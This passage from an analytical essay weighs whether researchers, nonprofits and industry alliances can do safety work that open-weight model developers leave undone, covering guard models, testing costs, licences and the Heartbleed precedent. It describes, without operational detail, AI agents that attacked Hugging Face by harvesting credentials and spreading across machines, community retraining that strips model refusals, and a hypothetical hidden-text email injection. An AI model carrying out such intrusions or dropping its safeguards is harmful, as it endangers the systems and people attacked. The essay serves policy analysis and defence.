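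They also borrow an argument from computer security. They quote CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which wrote that security experts generally think publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get the tools anyway. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face takes a similar view of AI models. In July 2026, Nvidia and other companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote open models for defence.

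This argument has merit because no developer can hire speakers of every language or foresee every use of its model, and a company that tests its own product has reasons to stop looking before it finds an expensive problem. Mistral's claim that its customers are best placed to choose their own safety controls is also partly right, since a bank and a children's game need different controls.

### Extra work and replacement work

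Outsiders clearly add safety work, but it is much harder to show that the developer can therefore do less. The outsiders' work would have to do the same job as the developer's, happen early enough and reach the copies that cause harm. A guard model that a bank installs meets none of these conditions if the danger is a criminal asking a private copy about viruses.

Outside work can even make the developer's own work more valuable. If 20 research groups would each need a month to work out which data a model learned from, a developer who spends a week writing it down saves them 20 months in total. François and colleagues make a related argument that developers should document the data and human labour behind a model, because otherwise nobody can check whether someone has tampered with the model along the way.

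Few people who make the shared-work argument say outright that developers should do less. François and colleagues call the safety of the underlying model "crucial" and advise companies to compare safety benchmarks before choosing a model. The alliance wants openness combined with strong safeguards and rigorous evaluation. Mistral comes closest to saying developers should do less, because it has published little testing of its own while pointing to what its customers can do.

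François and colleagues concentrated on accidental harm and on deliberate misuse by people with little skill, and left highly capable attackers for separate study. They mostly considered steps taken after a model's main training. Their evidence is therefore strongest for problems that honest companies want to solve in their own products, and it does little to show whether outsiders can make up for a developer that never filtered its data or tested whether its model would help with weapons.

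### Who does the work, and who pays

#### Research and testing

Some research is possible only with the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that researchers often need direct access to a model's internal workings to study them, which a service that returns only answers doesn't provide. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1 as a release that let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Access to the weights can also improve measurement, because testers can see how much probability the model gives each possible answer. François and colleagues note that testers can't calculate some standard measures of accuracy without these probabilities.

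Companies pay for part of this research. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of tools that separate the internal activity of its Gemma 2 models into features that people can try to interpret. The release gave outsiders tools that would have been expensive to build, and it led more people to study Google's models. The results may also help developers of closed models, since those models work in much the same way.

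Outsiders can't make a developer use their work. EleutherAI and AISI published their data-filtering code, for example, but a filter protects a new model only if its developer runs it. Academic groups have also published methods for tamper-resistant training, but none of the developers that Casper and colleagues surveyed reported using one.

Taxpayers and donors fund most independent testing, through government centres such as CAISI and AISI and nonprofits such as FAR.AI and SaferAI. All of them can test a downloaded model without asking permission, which is an advantage over closed models. But they can't test every model, while a developer has to test only its own. At the earlier estimate of $41,000 for a basic tampering test, covering 1,000 models would cost $41 million, about four times CAISI's yearly budget.

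#### Guard models

Guard models are the clearest case of safety work that anyone can reuse. François and colleagues compared 20 filters and similar tools that developers can put around an open model. Meta made six of them, Google three and Nvidia two, so three large companies made more than half. The others include WildGuard, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and a classifier from HarmBench, a project for testing how well models refuse. None of the 20 comes from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot.

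IBM also publishes Granite Guardian, and Alibaba publishes Qwen3Guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifies content according to a policy that the user writes. Mistral's Shieldstral does something similar for text and images. The Next Web reported Mistral's claim that Shieldstral matches models seven times its size.

Almost all of these companies also release general-purpose models, so their guard models are mostly the developers' own safety work, which they give away along with those models. This is good evidence that some open-weight developers spend money on protections that others can run, but not that volunteers are doing the work that developers leave undone.

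Open weights make guard models cheaper to build, because a small team can adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Nvidia based its Aegis filter on Meta's Llama Guard, and the HarmBench classifier is a retrained Mistral model. Meta and Mistral have therefore helped other people protect systems that may not use their models.

The tools leave many gaps. Of the 20 that François and colleagues compared, 13 worked only in English. Most screened only text, and few tools of any kind monitored a system once it was in use. The gaps were worst for child safety, for which the team found no open benchmark. Existing filters mostly recognise abusive images that are already in a database, so they miss newly generated ones. Some filters also require permission to use.

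A guard model also creates work for the company that installs it. It slows the system down, takes up memory, blocks some harmless content and misses some harmful content. An early version of Google's Perspective filter rated comments as more toxic if they contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay", because those words often appeared in abusive comments in its training data. A host has to choose how strict the filter should be, test it on its own users' messages and repeat the tests as those messages change. Companies that buy access to a closed model usually get some of this work as part of the service, while companies that host an open model may each have to do it themselves.

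#### Shared tools

ROOST aims to avoid this duplication. Mozilla and Columbia helped launch it in early 2025 to build and maintain free safety tools that any online service can use. It began with about $27 million from foundations and technology companies, including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. It is more like a jointly funded supplier than a group of volunteers, which is probably a strength, because someone has to keep answering bug reports after the initial enthusiasm fades. Its tools help services moderate content, but they don't measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

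The Open Secure AI Alliance is much larger, at least on paper. It had 27 founding members at its launch on 27 July, according to Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders' hands* (2026). By late October, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* listed about 120 companies and organisations, all as inaugural partners. They include Mistral, Thinking Machines and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* reported the absence of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba are missing too, so the group includes few of the companies that make the strongest open-weight models.

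Members contribute free software. Nvidia released NOOA, a research framework meant to make the behaviour of AI agents easier to test and trace. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is working on a way to verify an agent's identity, and Microsoft offers a system in which several agents look for software bugs and debate whether each bug is real. Hugging Face contributed Safetensors, a file format for weights that prevents a downloaded model file from running hidden code. It protects the person who downloads the model but doesn't change what the model will do for them.

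Some of this work would have happened without the alliance. In *Open Secure AI Alliance*, LeMagIT found only one new contribution in the launch announcement, NOOA, and wrote that the alliance had yet to prove its practical value. Nvidia has since published more tools and proposed guidelines called SAFE, which it describes in *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Nvidia also sells the processors people need to run open models, so it profits if governments accept the alliance's view that those models are "defensive assets, not liabilities". The tools may still be good, but the launch contributions protect software and agents, and none tests a model for dangerous abilities or makes its safeguards harder to remove.

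### What GLM-5.2 did during the attack on Hugging Face

The alliance's main example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI later traced to its own models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset exploited flaws in the company's data-processing system. The attacking agents then collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal groups of machines over a weekend. An automated system that used a language model to sort security alerts flagged the attack.

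Hugging Face then needed to understand more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct the sequence of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours rather than the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

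Later accounts gave the model a larger role than Hugging Face did. Nvidia wrote that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the actions "and contain the intrusion", and Engadget wrote that Hugging Face switched to open models and stopped the attack. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis. It separately lists the steps that ended the attack, which included closing the original flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. The analysis presumably helped staff decide which credentials to replace, but the example doesn't support Delangue's larger claim that such systems can stop millions of attacks.

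GLM-5.2 was also useful partly because it didn't refuse. It had refused none of the tasks in SaferAI's test either, so the missing safeguard that helped a defender would also help an attacker. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was reporting the problem to the providers. A closed developer could reduce the problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted model in advance, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1, though the defender would still have to send its data to someone else.

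Not every victim could do what Hugging Face did with its skilled staff, powerful computers and good knowledge of open models. It sensibly advises others to choose and test a model before an attack, but a small hospital may have nobody to do that. Hugging Face also had to pay for its own defence. Z.ai's free model saved it money, but that isn't evidence that Z.ai had tested the model properly before releasing it.

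### Which jobs can outsiders take over?

Outsiders can take over much of the safety work around a model, but they have far less control over what goes into it or when it comes out.

| Safety work | What outsiders can do | What still depends on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Design filters and publish the code | Running a filter before training |
| Testing before release | Test the model if they get access | Giving access, and acting on the result |
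| Testing after release | Almost everything, given the hardware | Using the results for the next model |
| Training the model to refuse | Retrain their own copy | The official version that most people start from |
| Filtering requests and answers | Build, install and adjust filters | Filters on its own service |
| Monitoring for misuse | Watch their own customers | Watching its own customers |
| Repairing a flaw | Publish a corrected version | Replacing the official version and warning users |
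| Helping potential victims | Find and fix weak software | Giving defenders time before release |

Filtering training data is the hardest safety work for outsiders to take over. By the earlier estimates, it would have cost OpenAI about $42,000 to filter the data for a model like gpt-oss. To add the same protection after release, an outsider would have to retrain the model for about $4.2 million and would need the training data, which most developers don't publish. Anyone who preferred the original unfiltered version could still use it.

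Before a release, outsiders can do only what the developer allows. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 at public expense, but only Moonshot could delay the release, and it didn't. Early access is therefore much less useful unless the developer commits to acting on bad results.

#### Repairs reach only the people who want them

Tse and colleagues explain that when outsiders find a flaw after release, the fix works only if the people who built on the model choose to install it. How much this matters depends on the kind of flaw.

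Suppose hidden text in an email can take over an office assistant built on an open model. A university does the work the developer left undone and publishes a corrected version, which 70% of the companies using the model install because they would be the victims of an attack. If all the companies were equally at risk, this removes 70% of the danger.

Now suppose the flaw is detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous. The same university publishes a version without that knowledge, and again 70% of users install it. The danger hardly changes, because the few people who would misuse the knowledge keep the old version. Even if 99% of users switched, those people would probably be in the remaining 1%.

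Community work can replace much of a developer's effort against accidents, bias and attacks on honest users, but very little of the effort against deliberate misuse, the area where DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have reported the least.

### The community also removes safeguards

Some of the wider community's changes to open models have clearly made things worse. The people who improve these models and the people who strip out their refusals use the same tools and often the same websites. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. They also cite evidence that altered open image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material.

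For text models, a count in the thousands is a rough guide to the danger. Many of these models are small, and some are near-copies of one another. People also remove refusals for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction or analysing an attack like the one on Hugging Face. François and colleagues mention that FraudGPT and WormGPT, which were advertised to criminals, reportedly couldn't do what their sellers claimed. Downloads would be a better measure, but they don't show what anyone did with a copy. A single capable version can also be enough for an attacker.

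The largest models, such as GLM-5.3, probably have fewer such versions because retraining them is expensive, but that protection weakens as computing gets cheaper.

Hugging Face could take down harmful versions, which neither the developer nor volunteers can do. Casper and colleagues say that model-hosting sites struggle to identify models that break their rules. Researchers are developing methods to identify which model another was derived from using only the weights, which could make rule-breaking models easier to find. But taking a model down doesn't delete the copies people already have.

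#### What happens to rules on use

Developers can also try to limit misuse through a licence, in the hope that later versions of the model will keep the limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the licences of 500 leading models and found that 61.4% used permissive ones, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, which don't restrict what people do with the model. Another 17.8% had custom licences that list forbidden uses, and Google's Gemma models, which made up 3.4%, had a separate use policy. So only about one in five models had rules on use that a later version could inherit.

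Those rules are easily lost when others build on a model. Standard open-source licences don't fit well with lists of forbidden uses, and some prohibit adding restrictions to later versions. Someone who combines a model under such a licence with one whose licence forbids certain uses may be unable to obey both. It is also unclear which later models a licence covers. A retrained copy is clearly a derivative of the original, but it is harder to say whether a new model trained only on the original's answers is one.

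*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) found no licence declaration for more than a third of the items it studied. This doesn't prove that anyone removed a restriction, since the original may not have had one. But if a model's restrictions had a one-in-three chance of being lost each time someone modified and reposted it, only about 30% of the resulting models would still carry them after three rounds.

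The original licence's rules may remain legally binding even if a later page omits them, but a company can't easily follow rules it has never seen. The omission matters mainly for companies that would follow the rules if they saw them, since a criminal would ignore the licence anyway.

### A precedent from ordinary software

Supporters of open models often compare them with open-source software. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), published when the foundation joined the alliance, makes this comparison, noting how much of the modern economy runs on open-source software. That software's record is good overall, but it includes a famous failure that is directly relevant to who does the safety work.

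OpenSSL is free software that encrypts connections between browsers and websites. In 2012 its maintainers released a version with a small mistake, later named Heartbleed. An attacker could ask a server to repeat a short message but greatly overstate the message's length, and the server would send back other contents of its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. Anyone could read the code, but the mistake remained for two years. When it became public in April 2014, around half a million secure websites were vulnerable.

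Some of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, but only one person worked on it full time. The foundation behind it received about $2,000 a year in donations and earned the rest of its income from contract work. Each company could reasonably assume that others were checking the code. Within weeks of the discovery of the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others had promised the Linux Foundation nearly $4 million to support OpenSSL and similar projects. That effort later became part of the Open Source Security Foundation, whose work the Open Secure AI Alliance says it is building on.

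The alliance now asks companies and governments to pay for shared tests and attack simulators, "much as past generations invested in open source software". OpenSSL received much of that investment after the damage had occurred. If the same happens with open models, the funding will come after people have already downloaded a dangerous model.

Defenders of open source have a good reply. Closed software has had serious flaws that lasted for years as well, and outsiders had less chance of finding them. A Google engineer and a Finnish security company discovered Heartbleed independently, and both could study the code without permission. Other programmers could check the repair for themselves, and some started their own versions of OpenSSL because they no longer trusted the original. Openness didn't guarantee that anyone would look, but it helped those who did. (They were also paid to look, which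 fits the pattern with guard models.)

The comparison is unfair to OpenSSL in one respect, because its few maintainers had very little money, whereas companies such as Mistral and Z.ai can pay for basic testing without waiting for a charity or a rival to do it.

The comparison with open-source software is too favorable to open-weight models in some respects. A programmer can read a line of code and see what it does, but nobody can read 753 billion weights that way. The fix for Heartbleed was a short check on the length of a message, which the maintainers could add to the official version for everyone. No equally simple change removes a whole field of knowledge from a model, and a developer may not use an outsider's retrained version when it builds its next model.

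Users' motives also differ. Website owners hurried to repair OpenSSL because they and their customers were at risk, but someone who downloads a model to plan an attack wants the model's flaws to remain.
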